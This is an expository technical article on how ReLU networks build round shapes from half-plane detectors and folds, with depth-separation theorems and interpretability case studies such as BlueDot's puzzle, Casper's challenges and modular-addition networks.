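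Training alone can produce the even arrangement. In *Neural Polytopes*, Hashimoto, Naito and Naito (2023) trained small networks without biases to output 1 at about 10,000 random points on a circle. Each hidden unit computed an absolute value, so it was equivalent to two ReLU detectors pointing in opposite directions. With two to seven units, the contour where the output equals 1 was a regular polygon with twice as many sides as units. On a sphere, three units gave an octahedron and six gave an icosidodecahedron, a solid with 20 triangular and 12 pentagonal faces. These networks only had to learn a round shape. A text classifier that stores its country feature roughly as a disc also has half-plane detectors, but it had to learn them alongside everything else.

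### Uneven directions and weights

Real detectors won't be perfectly even. To see what happens then, we can split each neuron into a linear part and an absolute value, max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, as a proof in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) does. A sum of detectors with weights aᵢ becomes

Σ aᵢ max(0, uᵢ·v) = q·v + ½ Σ aᵢ |uᵢ·v|, with q = ½ Σ aᵢuᵢ.

The absolute values are the same at v and −v, so they can only produce shapes that are symmetric about the centre. The term q·v adds a tilt, which vanishes when the weighted directions sum to zero, as they do for evenly spaced detectors with equal weights.

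Suppose there are many evenly spaced detectors, but the weights are larger on one side, following 1 + 0.3 cos φ as the direction φ goes round. The average becomes r/π + 0.075 r cos θ, and its contours are exact ellipses with one focus at the point where the boundaries meet. They are still nearly round, since the short axis is 97% of the long one. But the middle of each ellipse has moved away from that point by about 24% of half the long axis. So a one-sided imbalance mostly shifts the disc. (The added term is a cosine of the angle, and networks trained on modular addition also build cosines by summing ReLU neurons.)

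An imbalance between two axes stretches the disc instead. If the weights follow 1 + 0.3 cos 2φ, detectors facing either way along the x-axis have weight 1.3 and those along the y-axis have weight 0.7. The tilt is zero and the average tends to

(r/π)(1 + 0.1 cos 2θ).

A contour is then 1.22 times as long along the y-axis as along the x-axis, and it stays within about half a percent of a true ellipse. It is much less uneven than the weights, which differ by a factor of 1.86, because each detector responds across half the plane and overlaps with many others. Crowding more detectors along one axis has the same effect as raising the weights there. The contour is an exact ellipse if the weight vectors are an even set multiplied by one fixed matrix, and the average then tends to 1/π times the length of a linearly stretched copy of v.

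### How many sides a given error needs

The best circle to compare with a polygon runs midway between its inner and outer radii. If the polygon strays from this circle by at most a fraction δ of the radius, then

(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) = cos(π/n), so δ = tan²(π/2n).

When the error δ is small, it is about π²/4n², so the polygon needs about π/(2√δ) sides. An error of 1% takes 16 sides, 0.1% takes 50 and 0.01% takes 158. Making the error ten times smaller takes only about three times as many detectors, so a disc in a plane needs few detectors unless it has to be very precise.

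This square-root law also applies beyond circles. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved that when depth is fixed, the number of neurons needed to approximate any smooth non-linear function to within ε grows at least as fast as a power of 1/ε. For one hidden layer, the power is one half.

### Folding by depth

Extra layers get round this limit by folding. Consider a function g on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half and falls back to 0 over the second:

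g(x) = 2x for x < ½, and 2(1 − x) for x ≥ ½.

Two ReLU neurons compute g on this interval, as 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½). The function folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. A second layer that applies g again folds both halves at once, because the first layer has already laid them on top of each other. After m layers the result is a sawtooth with 2ᵐ straight pieces. This construction comes from Matus Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), which uses it in an argument based on counting pieces. Adding neurons within a layer adds their pieces, but composing layers multiplies them, so a network with l layers of n ReLU neurons each has at most (2n)^l pieces along a line.

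A zigzag doesn't look much like a curve, but Yarotsky showed how to make a parabola from several of them. Writing g_s for g applied s times, the function

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ

agrees with x² at 2ᵐ + 1 evenly spaced points and is straight in between. For m = 1 it goes from (0, 0) to (½, ¼) to (1, 1). The formula depends on a special property of x². A straight line joining two points of the parabola is too high by h²/4 at its midpoint, where h is the horizontal distance between the points, and this is true anywhere on the parabola. Every piece therefore needs the same correction at every stage, and one sawtooth supplies it to all of them together.

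With m folds, the largest error is 2^(−2m−2), so each extra layer divides it by four. Five folds give 32 pieces and an error below 0.00025. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 31 neurons to produce 32 pieces, since each neuron adds at most one kink.

A network can form a disc by taking |x| and |y|, approximately squaring each, adding the results and comparing the sum with 1. With five folds, the boundary stays between radius 0.99976 and radius 1. This takes about 30 neurons, including those that carry the running total forward. A single layer of opposite pairs would need 144 detectors to make the boundary as round.

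A network can also fold the plane. *Deep Radial Kernel Networks* (2017) uses folds along lines through the origin. Each fold reflects one half of the plane onto the other and takes four ReLU neurons. The first fold turns a disc into a half-disc, and the second turns that into a quarter-disc. After k folds, every point lies in a sector that spans 1/2ᵏ of a full turn, and distance along the middle of the sector is close to r. In the original plane, the contours of this distance are regular polygons with 2ᵏ sides. Four folds take 16 neurons and give 16 sides, the same number as 16 detectors in one layer, but eight folds take 32 neurons and give 256 sides. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, thinks that folds in several dimensions deserve more study and that they are closer to what ordinary deep networks do than folds of an interval are.

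It is less clear whether this saving matters in practice. In the textbook form of Telgarsky's theorem, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), any network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons has an average error of at least 1/32 when approximating a sawtooth network with on the order of L² layers and L² neurons. As the same work notes, this doesn't prove that training will find the compact deep version. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the size of the weights instead of counting neurons, and for a sawtooth with L folds that measure grows exponentially with L at every depth. Discs pose a similar problem in optimisation. A standard polygonal description of the disc, due to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, gains accuracy in repeated steps, but *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation* (2026) proves that its equations become exponentially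 ill-conditioned as the steps accumulate.

There is some evidence that trained networks fold. In a single ReLU layer, a straight path crosses each boundary at most once, so the number of neurons whose state differs from their state at the start of the path never decreases. In a deeper network, it can. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses these decreases to measure folding and applies the measure to networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In *The Space Between*, Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) report that folding increases with depth in networks that generalise well and decreases when the generalisation error rises. These results show that activation patterns can move back towards the starting pattern along a straight path, but not that the networks use folds to compute squares or distances.

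### Balls in many dimensions

The recipe of squaring, adding and thresholding carries over to a ball in d dimensions. One hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the output weights of that layer add them up, and a second hidden layer turns the squared distance into a sharp step. The number of neurons grows only polynomially with d. A network with one hidden layer has to manage without the second step, and several theorems show that this can be exponentially more expensive. (The papers call these networks "depth 3" and "depth 2", because they count the output as a layer.)

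Eldan and Shamir proved the original result in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015). For every large enough input dimension d, they construct a function and a probability distribution over inputs. A network with two hidden layers of polynomial width can compute the function. But if a network has only one hidden layer, its mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d, however large its weights. The function is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on distance from the origin, and it alternates in sign across on the order of d² thin shells.

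The proof is based on frequencies. A neuron's output varies only along its weight vector, so all its frequencies lie on a single line through the origin of frequency space. The distribution used in the proof thickens each line into a tube. Far from the origin, a tube covers only an exponentially small part of a sphere in high dimensions, so it takes exponentially many tubes to cover much of the sphere. A rapidly oscillating radial function has frequencies spread over the whole sphere, so the tubes from a few neurons leave most of them uncovered.

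*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) extended this to the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. Eldan and Shamir's function is a sum of such functions for balls of different radii, with plus and minus signs. If narrow networks with one hidden layer could approximate every ball accurately, adding those networks together would approximate Eldan and Shamir's function, which is impossible. This step weakens the result, so in d dimensions the guaranteed error for a ball is only a constant divided by d⁴ (100 million when d is 100), and it holds for a specially constructed distribution.

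Safran and Shamir also trained networks to fit a ball in 100 dimensions, using 500,000 points whose distances from the center were spread evenly between 0 and 2. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons, about 10,000 parameters, fitted the ball clearly better than a network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons and about 80,000 parameters. Each doubling of the single layer's width helped less than the one before. For practical purposes, this experiment is more persuasive than the theorem, although it covers only one target and one training recipe.

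Whether a network needs exponential width depends on how sharply the function varies and how accurate the network must be. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, considered radial functions on the unit ball whose slope is at most 1. One hidden layer is enough, with width polynomial in the dimension d if the error ε is fixed, or polynomial in 1/ε if d is fixed. No width polynomial in both d and 1/ε works for all such functions. The bound for fixed ε is large, though, because the exponent of d grows like ε⁻⁹.

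Later results replace some of the special assumptions with others:

- Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, obtained an exponential gap at constant accuracy inside the unit ball, with a function of bounded slope. It isn't radial, and the shallow network's weights must not be exponentially large.
- Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, returned to radial functions and used an ordinary Gaussian distribution. Their function, sin(4π√d ‖x‖²), oscillates rapidly, and their bound also limits the weights. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system.
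- Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved an exponential gap between every depth and the next, with no limit on the weights, but with inputs at exponentially large distances from the origin. He also notes that for inputs spread uniformly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to a fixed accuracy.

These theorems are weak evidence against discs in hidden layers, because d is the number of dimensions the ball extends in, not the number of dimensions in the layer. A disc in a two-dimensional plane needs only detectors that vary within that plane, even if the layer has thousands of dimensions.

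The theorems also require the network's output itself to match the target, which is a step from 1 to 0. The average of half-plane detectors is a cone that rises steadily with distance, but a threshold turns it into a step. If only the position of the boundary matters, this works passably even in high dimensions. With N detectors facing random directions, the average at a typical point is proportional to its distance r, with a relative error of about 1.5/√N in any dimension. Ten thousand detectors would measure the distance of most points to within a few percent. The error will be larger in some directions, and making every direction accurate is much harder.

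### A network fitted to rings

The trading firm Jane Street has published pictures of the whole process in a small trained network. The network takes the two coordinates of a point in the plane as inputs and was trained to reproduce a pattern the firm calls the Jane Street rings. Its first two layers have eight neurons each. Eight lines in general position divide a plane into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions, so only 37 of the first layer's 256 activation patterns can occur, and 32 of them are visible in the picture.

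The second layer's boundaries bend where they cross those of the first. Circular structure appears by the third layer, and later layers refine it. *Seeing neural nets, piece by piece* describes an animation by Jane Street researcher Ricson Cheng in which brightness shows the output and hue shows its slope. As the weights change gradually from random to trained values, the plane starts out divided into a few polygons and tends to end up divided into many.

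The networks in the pictures use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.02 instead of replacing them with zero, because small ReLU networks often got stuck in training. The output is still exactly linear in each region, so the rings consist of flat pieces. Their roundness is judged by eye. Jane Street gives no accuracy, no count of regions in the finished network and no comparison of the rings' inner and outer radii with those of a circle. The pictures also don't show whether the network makes its rings by balancing detectors around a centre, folding the plane or fitting short segments side by side.

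## A text classifier that stores one feature as distance from a centre

The text classifier in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) answers yes/no questions about short texts, and one of its hidden layers stores the answer to one of those questions roughly as distance from a centre. Jane Street's network produced round shapes because its task was to copy a round pattern, but this classifier has no such task. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, invited the public to find the feature and explain how the layer represents it. The contest page lists about 150 correct submissions but gives no official explanation, so the evidence comes from solvers' measurements.

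### The network and its odd feature

The classifier starts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small pre-trained language model that turns each text into 384 numbers. BlueDot kept this model frozen and trained five more layers on top. The first four apply ReLU. The fifth outputs eight scores, one per feature: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and whether its sentiment is positive. A text can have several features at once, and the network classifies each feature correctly more than 95% of the time.

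BlueDot's "layer L" is the output of the third ReLU, a list of 64 numbers. Only one more ReLU layer, also with 64 neurons, and the output layer come after it. Solvers number the layers differently, so those who count from zero call it "hidden 2", and one solver calls it the second layer.

One solver trained two probes per feature on layer L, a linear one and a small network with one hidden layer, and scored them by AUC. AUC is the probability that a random text with the feature scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For seven features, both probes scored at least 0.995, but for country the linear probe scored 0.487 and the non-linear one 0.987. Linear probes can detect country in the neighbouring layers, where another team measured accuracies of 0.99 one layer earlier and 0.96 one layer later, compared with 0.43 at layer L.

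### A slab, an XOR or a disc

Solvers agreed that country was the odd feature, but they described its geometry in three ways.

The solver with the two probes arrived at a slab, after trying simpler ideas. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean gave 49.5% accuracy, as it would if the two classes had the same centre. The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. The solver then trained a quadratic probe, a logistic regression that also receives the squares and products of its inputs. Its score has the form

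s(z) = zᵀAz + w·z + b,

where A is a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular axes, and each eigenvalue gives the effect on the score of moving along its axis in either direction. On the first eight principal components, this probe reached an AUC of 0.973, and the eigenvalues were

−8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70.

The first is more than three times the size of any other, so the score for country falls fastest along that axis. The axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944. It also lay close to the linear food probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.87. Using only the square of each text's position along the food direction, the solver got an AUC of 0.976. The solver concluded that the network uses one axis for two features, with the sign of a text's position giving food and its distance from zero giving country.

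A second team called the layout an XOR with food. They projected the activations onto the axis that separates country within a food group, then multiplied the result by the sign of food. A linear probe on this product had an accuracy of 0.93, up from 0.43. They also searched for a single coordinate that controls the answer and reported that replacing its value flipped the network's output.

The contest's runner-up found a disc by training probes that reduce the 64 activations to k numbers with a linear projection and then feed those to a small non-linear classifier. With k = 2 the accuracy was 0.973, slightly above the 0.967 of a probe that used all 64 activations. The learned projection had skewed and stretched the plane, so the runner-up corrected for that before measuring distances. Texts that mention a country then formed four small clusters around the centre, with the other texts farther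 out. Direction from the centre identified food with an accuracy of 0.983 and sentiment with 0.980, but country with only 0.463.

### One layout behind the three descriptions

A simplified layout shows how all three can fit the same texts. The sign of x gives food, and the sign of y gives sentiment. Texts that mention a country are at (±2, ±1) and the others are at (±4, ±2), which makes eight clusters.

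| Food | Country | x | x times the sign of food | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| yes | no | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| no | yes | −2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| no | no | −4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The classes with and without a country both have their mean at the origin, so a logistic regression on x and y cannot separate them. But the slab −3 < x < 3 separates them perfectly, and so does a disc of radius 3. Multiplying x by the sign of food gives |x|, which carries the same information as the x² of the slab, so the XOR and the slab are two ways of writing the same calculation.

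The solver who found the slab had already tested for an XOR and rejected it, after checking whether the country label matched the AND, OR or XOR of any two of the other seven labels. The best of these 63 combinations matched the country label on 51.2% of texts, which is chance level. The country and food labels are also independent in the data. Their four possible pairings occurred 368, 386, 381 and 365 times in a sample of 1,500 texts.

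The XOR that the other team found involves a variable with no label. In the simplified layout, x averages 3 for food texts and −3 for the rest. Let e be true when a text's x is above the average for its group. Food texts that mention a country have x below their group's average, while other texts that mention a country have x above theirs. So e is true when exactly one of food and country is true, which makes country the XOR of food and e. Because e is defined by the activations, no search through the labels could have found it. The label test shows that country is a feature in its own right, and the geometric test describes how the layer stores it.

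The choice between a slab and a disc is less clear-cut. In the plane of the quadratic probe's two leading axes, a slab would have one non-zero eigenvalue and a round disc would have two equal ones. If we ignore the linear term, the measured values of −8.47 and −2.58 give an ellipse about 1.8 times as long as it is wide, which is between the two. The runner-up's figures are no more decisive. A single projected coordinate predicted country with an accuracy of 0.947, and distance from the centre of the plane reached 0.948. Only the probe that could draw any shape in the plane reached 0.973.

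So the texts alone give little reason to prefer the disc. The network's behaviour between and beyond the clusters is better evidence. The runner-up placed activations across the plane, kept their other 62 dimensions fixed and recorded the network's outputs. The network predicted a country inside an ellipse around the centre and no country outside it. This closed boundary fits a disc better than a slab, which would be open at both ends. However, most of these positions may never arise from real text, so the closed ends are evidence more about the network's readout than about the data.

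### How the linear copy disappears and returns

The runner-up also worked out how country stops being readable by a linear probe at layer L and then becomes readable again.

Before the ReLU at layer L, the network stores country twice, once linearly and once radially. Almost all of the linear copy is in 53 of the 64 neurons, whose preactivations are negative for nearly every text. A linear probe on these 53 preactivations had an accuracy of 0.981, compared with 0.476 for a probe on the other 11. Distance from the centre of the disc predicted country with an accuracy of 0.931 at this stage.

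The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which removes the linear copy and leaves the radial one, for which the accuracy was 0.948 afterwards. The disc must have formed before this step, because an affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the previous layer's activations but cannot turn a linear feature into a radial one. The previous layer therefore already contained both copies. The team with the XOR interpretation had described layer L as the place where the network folds country into an XOR. The runner-up's measurements suggest that the fold happened earlier and that layer L only removes the linear copy. Nobody seems to have traced how the earlier layers made the disc.

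The next layer reads the disc with half-plane detectors. The runner-up examined the 16 neurons that matter most for country. All 16 work in roughly this way and face outward in different directions, so their outputs add up to an approximate distance from the centre. The output layer can then compute something like

country score = c − Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·z + bᵢ),

with positive weights aᵢ, where z is the activation vector at layer L. The score is high near the centre and falls in every direction, and each detector is now an ordinary coordinate that a linear probe can use.

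This is the construction from the previous section, with less regular detectors. The runner-up attributes the elliptical boundary to their uneven spacing. That fits the earlier calculations, where 16 evenly spaced detectors were enough for a nearly round boundary, and crowding them along one axis shortened the boundary in that direction. If the short axis is close to the food direction, as the quadratic probe indicates, more of the detectors, or the stronger ones, should face along that direction. This would be easy to check from the weights.

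It isn't clear that ordinary training would produce any of this. The solver who found the slab explains it as superposition, with food and country sharing an axis because the network had too few directions, though the layer doesn't seem short of room, since 53 of its 64 neurons are almost always off. The runner-up suspects that BlueDot trained the network to defeat a linear probe at this layer, which would explain why a good linear copy disappears there and nowhere else. BlueDot says that most networks represent features linearly and this one doesn't. The puzzle is good evidence that a ReLU network can store a feature as a disc and read it back with half-plane detectors, but poor evidence that networks often do so.

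### Moving activations towards and away from the centre

To test whether the network uses the disc, the runner-up moved each text's activation towards or away from the centre, keeping its direction and its other 62 dimensions the same. Moving texts without a country inward made the network predict "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outward removed that prediction in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. Distance in this plane therefore has a strong and specific effect on the country score.

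A probe can find a plane that predicts country even if the network uses a different one. To check this, the runner-up computed the gradient of the network's country output at each text, which requires neither a probe nor the true labels. The gradient is the direction in the 64 dimensions that changes the output fastest. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in the gradients, so the network's readout is close to two-dimensional.

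The probe's plane and the gradient plane had an overlap of 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. Other training runs of the probe gave overlaps between 0.33 and 0.76, with higher values for the more accurate probes. If the overlap is the root-mean-square cosine of the angles between the planes, which would give the 0.18 for random planes, then 0.757 corresponds to a tilt of about 41 degrees, so the match is looser than it sounds. Random planes confined to the 11 neurons that are regularly on would also score higher, at about 0.43. However, some of the tilt may involve neurons that are almost always zero, where it would make no difference.

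In a last test, the runner-up gave every text the same average position in the probe's plane. Accuracy on country fell to 0.501, and the other features lost at most about two percentage points. The runner-up concluded that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane. But the average position is probably close to the centre, where the network answers "country" whatever the text. Since about half the texts mention a country, we would expect an accuracy near 0.5 even if another copy existed and the network ignored it. A new probe trained on the remaining 62 dimensions would be a better test. The experiment does show that food and sentiment have copies elsewhere, because the network still predicted both after losing the angles that encode them.

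### What the linear regions would add

No one seems to have published an analysis of this network's linear regions, although the gradient check comes close to one. On each activation region of the last ReLU layer, the gradient of the country score is the sum of −aᵢwᵢ over the detectors that are on. The runner-up's gradients are in effect a sample of the regions' slopes, and the 97.3% figure means that nearly all of them lie in one plane.

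The next step would be to draw the regions. With the other 62 dimensions fixed, the boundary of each of the 16 main detectors is a line in the plane. Sixteen lines cut a plane into at most 137 regions, few enough to list. The "ellipse" is a polygon with a side in each region it passes through. If only these detectors affect the country score and all of them lower it, the polygon is convex, so each line crosses it at most twice and it has at most 32 sides. The other 48 neurons could add smaller bends. The fixed dimensions also act as biases that shift the lines, so each text has its own polygon. A region analysis could measure how much these polygons differ.

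It would also show what the activation patterns mean, which depends on where the lines run. If they all pass close to the centre, as in the evenly spaced construction, the regions are wedges and the activation pattern records a text's direction, which encodes food and sentiment. Country depends on how far out the text is within its wedge, so the pattern alone would give almost no information about it. If the lines instead run around the edge of the central clusters, all 16 detectors are off in the middle, and that single pattern means "country". The published description of the detectors fits either arrangement. The second would make it much easier to explain the network by grouping its activation patterns. Which arrangement holds also affects whether the curve or the pieces make the better explanation.

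### Two opposed groups of detectors in an image classifier

An earlier contest led to a simpler, better-tested version of the same readout. In 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT published two trained networks and asked researchers to recover the secret rule behind each one's labels. He thought researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings, too often chose problems they already knew how to solve.

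The first network classified images of handwritten digits into two classes with 95.58% accuracy. Casper later revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the classes depended on each image's L1 distance from one particular picture of a 1. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Images at a small or large distance were in class 1, and images at a medium distance were in class 0.

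A rule about distance from a point suggests a curved shell, but this one is nearly a slab. Let c be a pixel of the reference picture and x the same pixel in another image, both between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If c is exactly 0 or 1, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½).

This is affine in x. Summed over all pixels, the distance is a constant minus twice the dot product of the image with the reference picture, after ½ is subtracted from each pixel of the reference picture. The formula isn't exact because the reference picture has some grey pixels, but the images at medium distances still fill an approximate slab between two parallel hyperplanes.

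Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who solved the challenge, found this dot product by trial and error. Class 0 was a band of middle values, and a rule with two cutoffs agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They also examined a layer of 200 neurons just before the output. Images that resembled the 1 activated 48 of these neurons, and images that resembled its negative activated another 31. The remaining 121 did nothing useful. Projected onto two principal components, the activations formed a V, with one arm for each group of useful neurons and class 0 at the corner. Every useful neuron pushed the output towards class 1, so the network chose class 0 when neither group responded strongly.

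These are the two opposed detectors of a slab, but each is a group of neurons instead of a single neuron. This layer corresponds to the one after layer L in BlueDot's network, where the detectors have already made the feature linear again. BlueDot's detectors point in many directions around a plane, while these point in only two.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried to disable the detectors by setting them to zero, but the network then assigned nearly every image to class 1. The detectors for the negative have a resting value below zero, so zero counts as a weak response. Setting each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset instead worked as expected. Disabling the detectors for the negative reduced agreement with the original network to chance on images that resembled the negative, and barely affected images that resembled the 1. Disabling the other group had the opposite effect.

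They also used causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter. They gave useless neurons values from random images. A detector that should be inactive got its value from another image where it should be inactive, and one that should be active got its value from an image with a similar dot product. With all these swaps made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. None of the three solvers of BlueDot's puzzle tested their whole account in a comparable way.

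Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted publishing the reference picture as a hint, because it allowed one person to find the rule by experimenting with the network's inputs, without examining its internals.

### A curved rule in a small transformer

The second network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer. It took two integers x and y from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper's rule included conditions such as x² < 200√y, so several boundaries between the labels were curved on the grid of inputs. All of the network's mistakes were near these curved boundaries.

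Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no sign of the formulas inside the network. After the attention layer, two directions in activation space were enough to separate the labels. A rule with straight boundaries, which gives 1 when an input is past a threshold in both directions, reproduced 97.4% of the network's answers. The next ReLU layer mostly turned this AND into a form that the output layer could read linearly. In a causal scrubbing test, about 94% of the answers were still correct, compared with 98.6% for the intact network. They concluded that the network had memorised the pattern of labels in compressed form and that nobody could recover the original rule from its weights. Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations.

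*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* argues that the network does have an algorithm, made of pieces. For a fixed x, the label changes at most twice as y increases, so a list of cutoffs for each x can reproduce the whole pattern. ReLU neurons are well suited to representing these cutoffs. If the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 20 and y = 21, a neuron like max(0, y − 20.5) can push the output towards 1, and one like max(0, 20.5 − y) can push it towards 0. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 matched the full network on 98.7% of inputs when the rest of their layer was set to zero. Each of the four pushed the output towards one label, either across whole rows of the grid or from one end of a row.

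The same analysis suggests a reason for the mistakes, which Casper had listed as unexplained. A linear probe after the attention layer recovered x perfectly but y only 78% of the time, so the network may be placing its cutoffs using an imprecise value of y. The network made no mistakes on rows with a single label, some on rows where the label changes once, and more on rows where it changes twice. The analysis is less well tested than the competing account because its author ran no independent check of the hypothesis. If it is right, the curves in Casper's rule exist in the network only as cutoffs that shift from one row to the next.

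## How ReLU neurons compute cosines in modular addition

Casper's transformer replaced the curves in its rule with cutoffs. Networks trained on modular addition come closer to computing a curve, the cosine, and researchers can trace how the outputs of their ReLU neurons add up to it.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Most of the networks in this literature add modulo a prime p such as 59. They take two numbers, a and b, and score every possible answer c. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

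Placing the numbers on a circle makes them wrap around automatically, as modular addition requires. Each number a sits at the angle ka, where k is 2π/p times a whole number called the frequency. Adding b means turning by kb, and full turns make no difference. A candidate answer c gets the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer, but the margin can be tiny. With p = 59 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Networks use several frequencies because answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

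Training finds these circles because the data have the same symmetry. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the fact that increasing a by one shifts the right answer by one, whatever b is. The tables that pair each b with its answer, one table for each a, are therefore shifted copies of one another, and sines and cosines are the patterns that such shifts change only in phase. Early in training, each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others, and one that is slightly stronger than the rest increases its lead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, find that the frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that started out large, with well-matched phases in the neuron's input and output weights. Both teams derive this mainly for smooth activation functions, and their experiments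 with ReLU agree. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives a case where training a single ReLU neuron doesn't produce a single frequency.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed account in 2023, for a one-layer transformer. The network places a and b on circles, then multiplies their coordinates to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as

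cos(ka + kb) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock. The clock method doesn't explain how a ReLU layer, which has no built-in way to multiply its inputs, contributes to such a product. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to the attention heads, while Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, place it in the ReLU layer.

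Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention, which simply averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, and the regions around these lines look like opposite slices of a pizza. The network then has to double the angle, which gives the scores

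|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

With this network restricted to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The pizza method fails when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction.

According to Yip and colleagues, Zhong's team ran every pair of inputs through the ReLU layer and established that it doubles the angle. This confirms what the layer does but doesn't explain how its weights do it.

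### Doubling an angle with ReLU

Yip and colleagues found the answer in the neurons' phases. Neuron i has a phase φᵢ, and its preactivation is the average of cos(ka + φᵢ) and cos(kb + φᵢ), which equals

cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron with this frequency, so it only scales the result. (A negative sign is harmless, because it acts like adding half a turn to every φᵢ, and that leaves 2φᵢ unchanged.) The neuron's output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ), a cosine of twice the phase. Writing s for k(a + b)/2, the neurons together compute a weighted sum of the terms

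max(0, cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ).

To see what this adds up to, we can write the rectified cosine as a Fourier series:

max(0, cos t) = 1/π + ½ cos t + (2/3π) cos 2t − (2/15π) cos 4t + (2/35π) cos 6t − …

Cutting off the negative half of the cosine has created a second harmonic, cos 2t, with coefficient 2/(3π). Now set t = s + φ, multiply by cos(kc + 2φ) and average over all phases φ. Terms that oscillate a different number of times from cos(kc + 2φ) average to zero. Only the second harmonic is left, and the average of cos(2s + 2φ) · cos(kc + 2φ) is ½ cos(2s − kc). The total is

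(2/3π) · ½ · cos(2s − kc) = cos(k(a + b − c))/(3π).

This is the required score. If θ is the angle s − kc/2, it is cos(2θ)/(3π).

Yip and colleagues write the same result as an integral over a full turn of φ, which gives ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)). Each neuron contributes a rectangle whose height is the integrand at φᵢ and whose width is set by the size of the neuron's weights. The sum of these rectangles approximates the integral, so they describe the layer as a numerical integrator.

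Each neuron detects a half-plane in the plane of midpoints, like the neurons that formed a disc. Those neurons had equal output weights, so their sum depended on distance from the centre. Here the output weights go through two cycles as the neurons' directions make one full turn, so the sum depends on twice the midpoint's angle. The function is still linear in each wedge between the neurons' boundaries. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2, which averages to zero over the neurons, and |x|/2, which contributes the second harmonic.

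### Eight neurons on a 12-hour clock

Take eight neurons with phases 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and let them add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30°. The common factor is 0.259, which we can divide out, and each neuron then outputs max(0, cos(15° + φ)). Four neurons are on:

| Phase | Output | Weight for 12 | Weight for 1 | Weight for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.966 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
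| 45° | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| 270° | 0.259 | −1 | −0.866 | −0.5 |
| 315° | 0.866 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| **Average over all eight neurons** | | 0.0884 | 0.0994 | 0.0838 |
| **Exact value, cos(k(a + b − c))/(3π)** | | 0.0919 | 0.1061 | 0.0919 |

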